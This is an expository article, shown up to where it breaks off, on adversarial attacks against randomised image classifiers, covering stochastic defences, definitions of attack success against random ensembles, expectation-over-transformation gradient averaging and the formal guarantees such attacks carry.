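# Adversarial attacks on randomised neural networks and their formal guarantees

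## Neural networks with random outputs, and why randomness was proposed as a defence

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A stochastic classifier is a model whose answer depends partly on chance. It may give the same picture two different labels on two runs, because each prediction involves fresh noise, a random resizing, random weights or a randomly chosen model. Since about 2017 researchers have proposed such models as a defence against adversarial examples. Many of these defences looked strong at first because their designers tested them with attacks built for fixed networks. Researchers now study how to attack random networks properly, and what can be proved about such attacks, as a separate subject.

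### Adversarial examples and how to make one

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a typical adversarial example. An image network called VGG correctly labels a photograph as a king penguin, but adding a faint pattern changes the label to "chihuahua". The pattern had to be magnified tenfold to be visible on the page.

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the size Xie and colleagues use, has 268,203 of them, each between 0 and 255. The attacker adds a second list, the perturbation, whose size cannot exceed a perturbation budget ε. The norm is the rule for measuring that size. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest single change, so ε = 2 lets the attacker change every number by up to 2. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker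 can make small changes to many numbers or large changes to a few. Changing all 268,203 numbers by 2 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1,036. With the same ℓ2 length, the attacker could instead change about sixteen numbers by the full 255 and leave the rest alone. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, treat both norms as stand-ins for "a human would not notice", which is hard to write as a formula.

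Small changes to an image can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained an undefended network to 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of one step out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 66.3%, and a budget of two steps reduced it to 56.4%.

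How the attacker finds the perturbation depends on access. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the answers, which may be confidence scores or a bare label. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and therefore the gradient: for each number in the picture, how fast the network's loss (a measure of how wrong it is about the true label) rises when that number goes up. The fast gradient sign method moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of its type, takes many smaller steps:

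xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y the true label, L the loss, ∇ₓ its gradient with respect to the picture, and α the step size. Π is the projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Suppose one number in the penguin photograph starts at 100, with ε = 2 and α = 1, and the gradient there stays positive. The first two steps raise the number to 101 and then 102. The third step would raise it to 103, but the projection returns it to 102. If the gradient later turns negative because the rest of the picture has changed, the number can come back down.

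Mądry and colleagues tested this procedure by starting PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of several test pictures. The final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better. But those experiments used fixed networks, whereas in a stochastic classifier the function L changes from one step to the next.

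### Where the randomness enters

Most of the theory uses the definition of a probabilistic classifier given in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023). Such a classifier assigns each input a probability distribution over labels and samples a label from it, whereas a deterministic classifier assigns each input one label. A draw is one realisation of the randomness, such as a noise vector or a set of weights. The white-box attacker in this setting knows everything about the model, including the distribution of the noise, but can neither predict nor influence the draw.

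The simplest way to make a network random is to randomise its input, either by adding Gaussian noise to the image or by transforming it at random. Xie and colleagues transform the image with two extra layers in front of an existing network. The first resizes it to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, and the second pads it with zeros to 331, placing it at a random position in the frame. This gives 12,528 possible patterns for each image. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) goes much further, chaining together transformations selected at random from a set of 25, each of them a weak defence on its own. The set includes JPEG compression, swirls, changes of colour space and several types of noise.

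Other defences randomise the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of the input image. In the stochastic activation pruning of Dhillon and colleagues, each activation gets a probability p proportional to its absolute size. The method makes r random picks with replacement, keeps every activation picked at least once and sets the others to zero. It then divides each kept activation by its probability of being kept, 1 − (1 − p)^r. For example, with ten picks, an activation that accounts for a tenth of its layer's total is kept about 65% of the time and then multiplied by 1.54. This leaves each activation's average value unchanged, so the method works on a trained network without retraining. Dropout is a simpler method that switches neurons off with equal probability, whatever the size of their activations. Engineers normally use it only in training. *Protecting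 Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes "defensive dropout", which keeps it on when the network makes predictions, and another defence that adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer.

The defender can also randomise the weights. One way is to add noise to them at every prediction. Another is to train a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of a single set, and sample from that distribution. These kinds of randomness overlap. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues count activation pruning as a method that implicitly randomises the parameters, since switching off neurons amounts to changing the weights.

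A random ensemble, or mixture, has a finite set of complete classifiers, called members, and picks one for each prediction with fixed probabilities. Other defences add noise to the image before classifying it, then remove the noise with a second model, now often a diffusion model of the kind that generates images. The aim is to remove the attacker's pattern along with the noise.

### One draw or an average

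Each of these constructions can make a prediction in two ways, and the choice matters. A single-draw prediction is the output from one random draw. An averaged prediction combines the outputs from many draws on the same input, by averaging them or taking a vote.

Taking a majority vote over many draws makes a stochastic classifier behave almost like a fixed one, which helps when most draws are correct and hurts when most are wrong. Suppose a classifier labels an image of a penguin correctly on 70% of draws and labels it "chihuahua" on the rest. A vote over 101 draws is almost never wrong. If an attacker lowers the share of correct draws to 40%, a single draw is still right four times in ten, but the vote is nearly always wrong.

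Papers do not always make clear whether a prediction comes from one random draw or an average over several. Xie and colleagues use one random pattern per prediction. They run the whole test three times and average the accuracies, which steadies the measurement but does not change how each prediction is made. Dhillon and colleagues average the network's outputs over several passes.

### Why randomness should help

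Proponents have given three reasons. The most direct is that randomness makes the attacker's gradients less reliable. Xie and colleagues reasoned that an iterative attack such as PGD fits its perturbation closely to one network, so even a slight resizing might destroy the fit. They tested this on 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all of which their networks classified correctly before the attack. C&W, a strong iterative attack named after Carlini and Wagner, reduced the accuracy of the network Inception-v3 to 0%. When the same altered images went through the random layers first, accuracy was 96.9%. The single-step attack transferred better. At its largest perturbation budget, accuracy was 33.0% without the layers and 52.4% with them. On clean images, the layers lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points for Inception-v3 and by less for the other networks.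 In a public contest at the NIPS conference in 2017, a network trained on adversarial examples scored 0.924 with the layers and came second of 107 entries, compared with 0.773 and 56th place without them.

Those accuracies were measured against attackers who did not know the layers existed. Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the layers and prepared against one preset pattern or a handful, but did not test an attack on all 12,528 patterns, which they considered computationally impossible. An attacker can instead get a usable direction by averaging the gradient over a random sample of patterns, and attacks that do this have since defeated many defences of this sort.

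The second reason is that the attacker cannot know which model will answer. The standard comparison is matching pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always plays heads loses to an opponent who notices, but a player who tosses the coin loses only half the time, even if the opponent knows that the choice is random.

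Two classifiers can take the place of the two faces. Both label the penguin correctly, but one perturbation within the budget fools the first and a different one fools the second. The attacker always succeeds against either classifier alone. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between them after the attacker has committed to a picture, the attacker succeeds only half the time, provided no permitted perturbation fools both. If one perturbation fools both, the coin toss doesn't help. If only the first classifier is vulnerable, tossing the coin is worse than always using the second.

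Dhillon and colleagues based their case for activation pruning on this idea. They describe attack and defence as a zero-sum game in which the best strategy for either side is in general a random one, and add that a stochastic model "has more freedom to deceive the adversary". Their experiments support a more modest claim. Dropout added hardly any robustness. Pruning a network that had already trained on adversarial examples made little difference at small budgets and raised accuracy by 7.8 and 7.9 points at ℓ∞ budgets of 16 and 32. In most of these tests the attacker was better informed than Xie's, since it estimated the average gradient over many random prunings, but it usually took only a single step. The game also favours a defender who answers with one secret random draw, whereas the tested network averaged over several, which leaves less randomness hidden from the attacker.

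The barrage of Raff and colleagues extends the matching-pennies idea to an enormous number of possible models. They argued that, with enough transformations, there may not be a single perturbation that survives all the combinations. They claimed up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work under attack, even after accounting for the known ways a defence can hide its gradients, and reported results at budgets up to ε = 32. To support their explanation, they measured how much PGD changed direction between steps. With no transformations, successive steps had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.283 (1 would mean a straight line, 0 a right angle). With ten transformations it was 0.016, so successive steps were almost at right angles. Perhaps no good direction existed, but it is equally possible that one did and that gradients estimated from 40 draws each were too noisy to reveal it. Sitawarin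 (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, a talk mainly about the barrage, still described stochastic defences as poorly understood and lacking reliable tools for measuring their robustness.

The third reason is that averaging over noise makes proofs possible, and these proofs don't rely on the attacker being ignorant of anything. Adding random noise to the original penguin picture many times produces a cloud of noisy copies, and doing the same to the perturbed picture produces a second cloud. If the perturbation is short compared with the spread of the noise, the clouds overlap almost entirely, so the share of "penguin" answers cannot differ much between them, whatever the network does with individual points. If that share is high for the original picture, the majority label stays the same under every perturbation up to some length, including those from attacks not yet invented.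 This method is called randomised smoothing, and the proved bound is called a certificate. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which heavy noise reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, while light noise certifies only a small radius.

### Randomised defences in 2025 and 2026

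Researchers continue to propose randomised defences. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists random input transformations and random weights among the available defences, and researchers are still seeking proofs of robustness in work such as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025).

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the network's raw output scores by a random factor before converting them into confidences. The largest score stays the largest, so the label never changes, but a black-box attacker can no longer rely on small changes in the confidences to guide the attack. The paper reports up to 80% better robustness against one leading attack of this type, and acknowledges that the method does nothing against attackers who use only the label. *Robust Ensemble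 of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at fraud detection and similar security tasks. It trains many weak classifiers, each on a different subset of the input's features, and uses a random selection of them to answer each query. It measures robustness by how many queries an attacker needs. The experiments use synthetic data, so how the scheme would fare against real fraudsters is an open question.

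Both of these defend only against black-box attackers. Dhar and colleagues also aim to defend against white-box attackers, by adding fresh noise to the input and inside the network, and they give an ℓ2 certificate for the averaged predictions. Earlier, in 2017, Xie and colleagues expected that adding random layers to an adversarially trained network would protect it against both white-box and black-box attacks, but they gave no certificate.

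### Noise that stops when training stops

Some methods described as random use randomness only during training. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers on a graphics processor running below its normal voltage (0.806 volts instead of 1.031 in two of its three cases), which causes slight arithmetic errors at unpredictable moments. It reports that the resulting networks withstand PGD better than normally trained ones. At deployment the voltage returns to normal and the outputs are deterministic, so the paper's attack, plain PGD with 100 steps, does not need to average over random draws.

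A network trained with dropout is a stochastic classifier only if dropout keeps running at prediction. Dhillon and colleagues tested such networks with dropout on and with it off, and neither version was more robust than the undefended network. Dhar and colleagues draw fresh noise during both training and prediction, while Xie and colleagues apply random resizing only at prediction, to networks that are already trained. An attacker can often tell whether an unfamiliar model is stochastic by submitting the same picture several times and comparing the scores.

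## What counts as success against a random classifier

Against a fixed network, an altered picture either works or it doesn't. Against a stochastic classifier, the attacker can only aim for a high chance of error. Write f(x, r) for the label that the classifier gives to picture x on draw r, and y for the true label. The error probability is

e(x) = P( f(x, r) ≠ y ), taken over fresh draws r

and the attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that makes it as large as possible:

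maximise e(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Any wrong label counts. An attacker who needs the penguin to come out as "chihuahua" in particular has a different and harder problem.

For a random ensemble, e is a simple sum. If the defender picks member hᵢ with probability qᵢ, then

e(x′) = Σ qᵢ · 1{ hᵢ(x′) ≠ y }

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. The attacker adds up the probabilities of the members that x′ fools. With three members this takes three runs and the answer is exact. The random resizing of Xie and colleagues is also, strictly speaking, an ensemble, with 12,528 members, but an exact answer for a single candidate picture would take 12,528 runs. With Gaussian noise the possible draws are infinite in number, and the attacker has to estimate e from a sample.

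Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, state the same problem as minimising the expected accuracy, 1 − e. They call a perturbation adversarial only if it makes the accuracy strictly lower than on the clean picture. If the classifier mislabels the clean penguin picture on 30% of draws, a perturbation that leaves the rate at 30% is not adversarial.

### What the attacker knows

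These formulas assume the white-box attacker from *On the Role of Randomization* by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues. This attacker knows the distribution of the draws, which it needs to compute e, but does not know the next draw.

The attacker must not be able to influence the draw either. Dbouk and Shanbhag assume that the defender picks the member independently of the input, and call this assumption crucial. If a defender instead computed the random seed from the pixels, perhaps to make results repeatable, each picture would always get the same draw. A white-box attacker could work out which one, and the classifier would be an ordinary deterministic network with a complicated first step.

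### Which members one perturbation can fool

For example, an ensemble might choose among three members, h₁, h₂ and h₃, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To keep the geometry simple, the attacker in this example can move a penguin picture only along one line, by at most one unit to the left or right. All three members label the original correctly. Member h₃ mislabels the picture once it has moved at least 0.3 units in either direction, h₁ once it has moved at least 0.6 units to the right, and h₂ once it has moved at least 0.6 units to the left.

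*Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) defines a member's vulnerability region as the set of allowed pictures that the member mislabels. Here the region of h₁ runs from 0.6 to 1 on the right, and that of h₂ is the matching stretch on the left. They don't overlap, so no perturbation fools both members. The region of h₃ overlaps both. The error probability is therefore 0 near the original picture, 0.2 a little further out, 0.5 at the far left and 0.7 at the far right.

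An attacker who knew which member would answer could fool any of the three and would always succeed. Having to choose a perturbation before the member is drawn lowers the attacker's success probability by 0.3, from 1 to 0.7. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call this difference the matching penny gap, after the coin game. They also show that the highest error an attacker can cause always equals the largest total probability of members that one perturbation can fool together, even when there are infinitely many members to draw from.

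The attacker is therefore choosing between sets of members. *Lattice Climber Attack* ranks a set A at or below a set B if B contains every member of A and some allowed perturbation fools all of B. In the example, {h₃} ranks below both {h₂, h₃} and {h₁, h₃}. Neither of those two ranks below the other, because neither contains the other and the order does not depend on probabilities. This order is a lower semilattice. At the bottom is the empty set, where the attack fools no members, and moving up never lowers the error.

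The 2025 paper assigns to each set the pictures that fool all its members and no other classifiers. The earlier preprint, *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2023), uses a slightly different rule, the plain overlap of the members' regions, so a picture that fools three classifiers also counts towards every pair of them. In the example, {h₁} is foolable under the preprint's rule but not under the later one, because every picture that fools h₁ also fools h₃. The sets at the top of the order are the same under both rules.

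The example also shows why this problem is awkward for gradient methods. The error probability is piecewise constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. Attackers have to follow a smooth surrogate loss instead, which can lead to the wrong flat region. An attack that has reached an error probability of 0.5 on the far left would have to go back through the region of zero error to get to 0.7.

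### Effective, maximal and optimal attacks

*Lattice Climber Attack* defines three properties of an attack algorithm. Each must hold for every finite ensemble and every labelled input, so a good result on one image doesn't establish any of them.

An effective attack finds a perturbation that raises the error probability whenever one exists within the budget. In the example, it may stop at 0.4 units to the right, where it fools only h₃ and the error probability is 0.2. This guarantee becomes less useful as the ensemble grows, since fooling one member out of fifty is enough to satisfy it.

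A maximal attack returns a perturbation that fools a set of classifiers to which no other can be added within the budget. It cannot stop at {h₃}, because either h₁ or h₂ could still be added. It may stop at {h₂, h₃}, with an error of 0.5, because h₁ cannot be added.

An optimal attack reaches the highest error that the budget permits, which here is 0.7. When every member has a positive probability, an optimal perturbation always fools a maximal set, but if there are several maximal sets, a perturbation that fools one of them may not be optimal. The shortfall can be large. If two members have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and can be fooled separately but not together, an attack that fools only the second is maximal but reaches an error of only 0.1. Maximality is accepted as a goal because Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that finding the optimum is NP-hard even when all members are linear,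 so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always finds it.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) uses "optimal" in a different sense. Its optimal attack minimises the highest accuracy among all the members, and the attacker may choose at random between several perturbations. In the example, the attacker could toss a coin between the far left and the far right. This would fool h₁ and h₂ half the time each and h₃ always, so the error would be at least 0.5 whatever probabilities the defender chose. Against the actual probabilities, the average error would be 0.6, which is lower than if the attacker always went right. The 2019 definition suits an attacker who doesn't know the defender's probabilities, and the 2025 definition suits one who does.

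Dbouk and Shanbhag had earlier called an attack consistent if it finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists and every member labels the clean input correctly. *Lattice Climber Attack* presents effectiveness as a new name for this property, but its definition omits the condition that every member be correct on the clean input, so effectiveness is the stronger requirement. For example, if h₂ already mislabels the clean penguin, a consistent attack may return the picture unchanged, but an effective attack must still raise the error above 0.3 if some perturbation can do so.

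Dbouk and Shanbhag consider their condition "not too restrictive" because deep networks are usually very accurate on clean samples. That is less true of networks trained for robustness. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks trained with a boosting method on CIFAR-10, and its expected clean accuracy was 73.7%. Its average error was therefore 26.3%, so at least 26.3% of the test pictures are misclassified by at least one member before any attack. Consistency gives no guarantee on those pictures.

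The 2025 paper's remark that maximality provides effectiveness "for free" holds when every member classifies the clean picture correctly, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose h₁ already misclassifies the clean picture, so that the error starts at 0.5, and {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₃} are still the maximal sets. A maximal attack may end at {h₂, h₃}, where the error is again 0.5. This attack is maximal but not effective, because it has not raised the error, although {h₁, h₃} would have raised it to 0.7.

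### Single draws, votes and repeated attempts

All of these definitions use e, the error probability of a single draw. If the defender answers from one draw and the attacker has one try, e is the attacker's chance of success, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the attack's success rate by 20 percentage points.

With two possible labels, a vote over many draws is almost always right if the error e is below one half and almost always wrong if it is above. Raising e from 0.2 to 0.4, or from 0.7 to 0.9, therefore gains the attacker almost nothing. With more labels, the most common answer wins, so it also matters how the errors are spread. If a perturbation produces an error of 0.6, divided equally among three wrong labels, the correct label still wins with 0.4 against 0.2 for each of the others. A perturbation with a lower error of 0.52, all of it on "chihuahua", defeats the vote. If the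 defender averages confidence scores instead of counting votes, a few very confident wrong draws can outweigh many low-confidence correct ones, so e alone does not determine the outcome.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can resubmit the same picture and needs only one misclassification. If the classifier is right with probability p on each fresh, independent draw, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. If the error probability is 0.2 per draw, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so the attacker gets at least one error with probability of about 0.89.

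For the three-member ensemble, with two possible labels, the outcomes are as follows.

| Members fooled | Error on one draw | Chance that a vote over 101 draws is wrong | Chance of at least one error in ten single-draw attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 0.2 | less than one in a billion | 0.89 |
| h₂ and h₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| h₁ and h₃ | 0.7 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.9999 |

An attack that is effective but not optimal fails against the vote, though an attacker with ten tries does nearly as well with it as with the optimal attack. Evaluators therefore need to know how a defence will produce its answers in use before deciding which attack is strong enough to test it.

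Robust accuracy averages 1 − e over the test pictures, where e is the probability that the classifier gets an attacked picture wrong. This average can hide how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A robust accuracy of 50% could mean that the classifier is always wrong on half the pictures and never wrong on the rest, or that it is wrong half the time on every picture. If an attacker has ten attempts per picture and needs only one to succeed, accuracy stays at 50% in the first case but falls to about 0.1% in the second.

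### What kind of guarantee an attack carries

Papers on these attacks contain several kinds of claim that look alike. One is a theorem about the algorithm, which covers every input and every ensemble of a stated type. For example, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that their attack is maximal against any finite set of binary linear classifiers, given a suitable number and size of gradient steps. They also state that the proof does not extend to neural networks with many labels.

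If an attack is provably effective against a given kind of ensemble, its failure to raise the error on an image certifies that no perturbation within the budget can raise it. Without such a proof, failure may only mean that the attack was weak. A maximal attack that reaches an error of 0.5 does not rule out an error of 0.7.

An attacker who cannot run every possible draw can estimate e by testing a perturbation on n fresh draws and counting the errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent samples, guarantees with 95% probability that the observed share of errors lies within √(ln 40 / 2n) of the true e. That margin is about 0.14 for 100 draws and 0.014 for 10,000. Lucas and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture, which brings it below 0.005. The margin applies only to the perturbation tested, so the result gives an approximate lower bound on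 the highest error rate possible within the budget, but it cannot rule out a better perturbation.

An attack's success rate on a test set depends on the particular networks and images, so it need not follow the ranking that the theorems suggest. *Lattice Climber Attack* includes tests on an ensemble of eight CIFAR-10 networks trained to have dissimilar gradients. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attack that is provably maximal for linear members reduced accuracy to 15.9%. An attack that follows the average gradient of all the members, and has no such proof, reduced it to 3.9%. The comparison favoured this second attack, which had up to ten times as many steps and five restarts, and it did worse than the first on most of the other ensembles at that budget. Still, an evaluator who relied on the theorem alone would have overstated this ensemble's accuracy by 12 percentage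 points.

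## Attacks that average the gradient over random draws

When an attacker uses gradient ascent on a stochastic classifier's surrogate loss, the loss function changes with every random draw. A change to an image that raises the loss under one random resizing may lower it under the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore follows the gradient averaged over many draws. It is now the usual white-box attack on randomised defences.

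Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, originally devised EOT to make physical objects that fool a classifier from any viewpoint. The photographer's choice of angle, distance and lighting acts like a random transformation of the picture. An ImageNet network labelled their 3D-printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only two. They also altered 1,000 flat images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time and the correct one 0.9% of the time. A wider range of transformations generally required a larger perturbation, which is what a defender wants.

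### One step of the attack

Each step has five parts:

1. Sample m draws, r₁ to rₘ, from the defence's distribution.
2. For each draw, compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Average the m gradients.
4. Move every number in the picture by α, up or down according to the sign of the average, and project the result back inside the budget.
5. Discard the draws and sample new ones for the next step.

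Writing L(x, y; r) for the loss on draw r, this is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(xₜ, y; rⱼ) ) )

With one draw per step (m = 1), the attack is ordinary PGD on a network that changes at every step. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +5 on a quarter of the draws and −1 on the rest. The average is +0.5, so the attacker should raise the value. With one draw per step, the sign is negative three times out of four, so the value drifts the wrong way however many steps the attacker takes. With ten draws the sign is right about 76% of the time, and with a hundred about 98%.

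Drawing new samples at each step matters because a perturbation can fit a fixed set of draws too closely. This happened when Xie and colleagues attacked their own defence with a handful of preset patterns. However, sampling can take a lot of computation. For 3D objects, each new pose had to be rendered, so Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 poses at a time and reused up to 80% of them at the next step.

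The average of the m gradients is unbiased if its expected value equals the gradient of the expected loss:

E[ ∇ₓ L(x, y; r) ] = ∇ₓ E[ L(x, y; r) ]

This holds when the attacker samples from the defence's actual distribution, that distribution does not depend on the image, the attacker computes each gradient exactly, and the loss on each draw is smooth enough to swap the gradient and the average. The 0-1 error fails the last condition because its gradient on each draw is zero almost everywhere, even where Gaussian noise makes the error probability change smoothly.

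Real attacks often violate one of the other conditions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for operations without a useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. The attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass but uses the gradient of a smooth substitute on the backward pass, so the resulting gradient is only approximate. The substitute is often a function that leaves the picture unchanged. Activation pruning violates a different condition, because the probability of keeping an activation depends on the picture. Averaging gradients over sampled prunings ignores how a change to the picture changes the probability of each pruning.

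If the estimate is unbiased and the m draws are independent, its variance falls as 1/m and its typical error as 1/√m, so four times as many draws halve the typical error. Taking more draws does not remove any bias in the estimate.

### What stochastic gradient theory proves

Engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which also takes steps along noisy gradient estimates, so the theory of that method applies here. Its strongest results concern convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no local minima other than the global one. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise a convex function F over a budget region of diameter D, using unbiased gradient estimates with a root-mean-square length of at most G. After T plain projected steps of a suitable size, the average of the visited pictures satisfies

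E[ F(average picture) ] − min F ≤ D·G / √T

For D = 2 and G = 10, the gap is at most 0.2 after 10,000 steps and at most 0.1 after 40,000. This bound applies to plain gradient steps but not to steps that keep only the gradient's sign, as the +5 and −1 example shows.

Few attacks meet the convexity condition, even on linear models. An attacker who wants a linear classifier with softmax outputs to predict "chihuahua" minimises −log P(chihuahua), which is convex and remains convex when averaged over random rotations, shifts and rescalings. An attacker who will accept any wrong label usually maximises the loss on the correct label, "penguin", instead. The theorem does not cover this attack, because it maximises a convex function. Even where the theorem applies, its guarantee is for the surrogate loss, not the error probability.

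For deep networks the result is weaker. Saeed Ghadimi and Guanghui Lan gave a version of it in 2013. Suppose F is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Let V be the total variance of a one-draw gradient, summed over all the numbers in the picture, and Δ the distance between the starting value of F and its minimum. Without a budget, T steps of size η, with η no larger than 1/β, give

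average of E‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ / (ηT) + ηβV / m

The true gradient is therefore small, on average, at the images the attacker visits. Such an image could be an excellent attack, a poor local optimum or a point in a flat region where the attack has stalled. Networks built from rectified linear units do not satisfy the smoothness assumption. A perturbation budget also requires a modified measure of the gradient.

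With the best step size, the bound for a long run is 2√(2ΔβV / mT), which depends on m and T only through the total number of draws, mT. A thousand steps with ten draws each therefore have the same bound as 10,000 steps with one draw each, provided that the steps in the longer run are a tenth of the size.

### Averaging the losses or the outputs

Researchers use the name EOT for attacks that optimise different objectives. The 2017 paper averages the log-probability of the target label over draws, so it averages losses. An alternative is to average the network's output probabilities, then take the loss of that average. The choice can change which perturbation looks best.

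In a two-class problem with two equally likely draws, one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on one draw and 0.01 on the other, so it fools the classifier on only one of them. Another perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.45 on both draws, so it fools the classifier on both.

| True-class probabilities | Average of the losses | Loss of the average | Error on one draw |
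|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

An attacker who maximises the average cross-entropy would choose the worse perturbation, because a single very confident mistake adds 4.61 to the sum. The loss of the average probability ranks the two perturbations correctly, but narrowly. If the 0.9 were 0.8, the average probability would be 0.405 and its loss 0.90, so this loss would also be higher for the perturbation that fools only one draw.

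The loss of the average suits attacks on a defender who averages probabilities before answering. Both perturbations in the table succeed against that defender because the average probabilities, 0.455 and 0.45, are below one half. If the defender predicts from a single draw, this loss is only a rough guide to the error.

The two objectives also weight the draws differently. If the true class's score exceeds the other class's by z on a given draw, its probability p is the logistic function of z. The average of the losses weights each draw's ∇z by 1 − p. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, this gives the draw that is already misclassified about ten times the weight of the one that is still classified correctly. The loss of the average weights each ∇z in proportion to p(1 − p), so the correctly classified draw gets about nine times the weight of the other.

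An attacker who wants to maximise the loss of the average needs several draws per step. With one draw (m = 1), the two formulas are identical, so averaging over many single-draw steps amounts to maximising the average loss. With a few draws, the estimated gradient of the loss of the average is biased, because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average. This bias shrinks as m grows.

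A third option is to average the network's scores before converting them to probabilities. *Stochastic Security* (2020) defines the classifier itself by this average, and argues that evaluators should use enough draws to approximate the true average before calling an attack successful. Attackers and defenders at the time typically used about 10 to 30 draws. Averaging scores can also help when a network's probabilities are so close to 1 that their gradients vanish. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, found that attacking the averaged scores worked better than the usual attack on one of their random networks but not on another.

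### Attack draws and test draws

The attacker computes a perturbation on one set of random draws, and the defender predicts with another. Däubener and Fischer prove exactly when the perturbation still works on the defender's draws, for classifiers whose scores are linear in the input and whose predictions average over draws.

Take a picture that both sets of draws classify correctly before the attack. On the defender's draws, let M be the lead of the true label's score over that of a wrong label c, and let g be the gradient of that lead. The attack moves the picture by δ, and a is the angle between δ and −g, the direction in which the lead falls fastest. For linear scores, the picture keeps its true label if and only if every wrong label satisfies

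‖δ‖ < M / ( ‖g‖ · cos a )

If cos a is zero or negative, moving further along δ never gives label c the highest score, and the right-hand side is treated as infinite. With a margin M of 1 and a gradient length of 2, the attacker needs a perturbation of length 0.5 when the cosine is 1, length 1 when it is 0.5, and length 5 when it is 0.1.

For smooth but curved scores, they add a term to the denominator, which becomes ‖g‖ · cos a + (L/2) · ‖δ‖, where L bounds how fast a score's gradient can change. An attack that meets the new condition is guaranteed to fail, but one that violates it may fail too. Their proof applies L, the bound for one score, to the difference between two scores. The gradient of that difference can change twice as fast, so L should be replaced with 2L for the guarantee to hold.

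Accounting for curvature reduces the perturbation length guaranteed to be safe. With the same margin and gradient, a cosine of 0.5 and L = 20, this length falls from 1.0 for linear scores to 0.27 under the published formula and 0.20 under the corrected one. Neither condition is a certificate in the usual sense, since it covers one computed perturbation rather than every perturbation within a budget.

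The authors compared both conditions with the network's measured accuracy under attack on 100 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For small perturbations, the share of images meeting the linear condition was close to that accuracy. The share meeting the smooth condition dropped towards zero as the perturbations grew, although the network still classified many of the images correctly.

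### How many draws are enough

Däubener and Fischer conjecture that the expected angle grows with the variance of the gradient and shrinks with the length of its mean. They support this with a simulation using pairs of random 1,000-dimensional vectors. A simple approximation gives the size of the effect when the noise is spread over many directions.

Let μ be the mean gradient and V the total variance of a one-draw gradient. An average over m draws is μ plus noise with total variance V/m. In high dimensions the noise is nearly at right angles to μ, so the squared length of the average is about ‖μ‖² + V/m, while its component along μ is still about ‖μ‖. Dividing the component by the length gives

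cosine with the mean gradient ≈ ‖μ‖ / √( ‖μ‖² + V/m )

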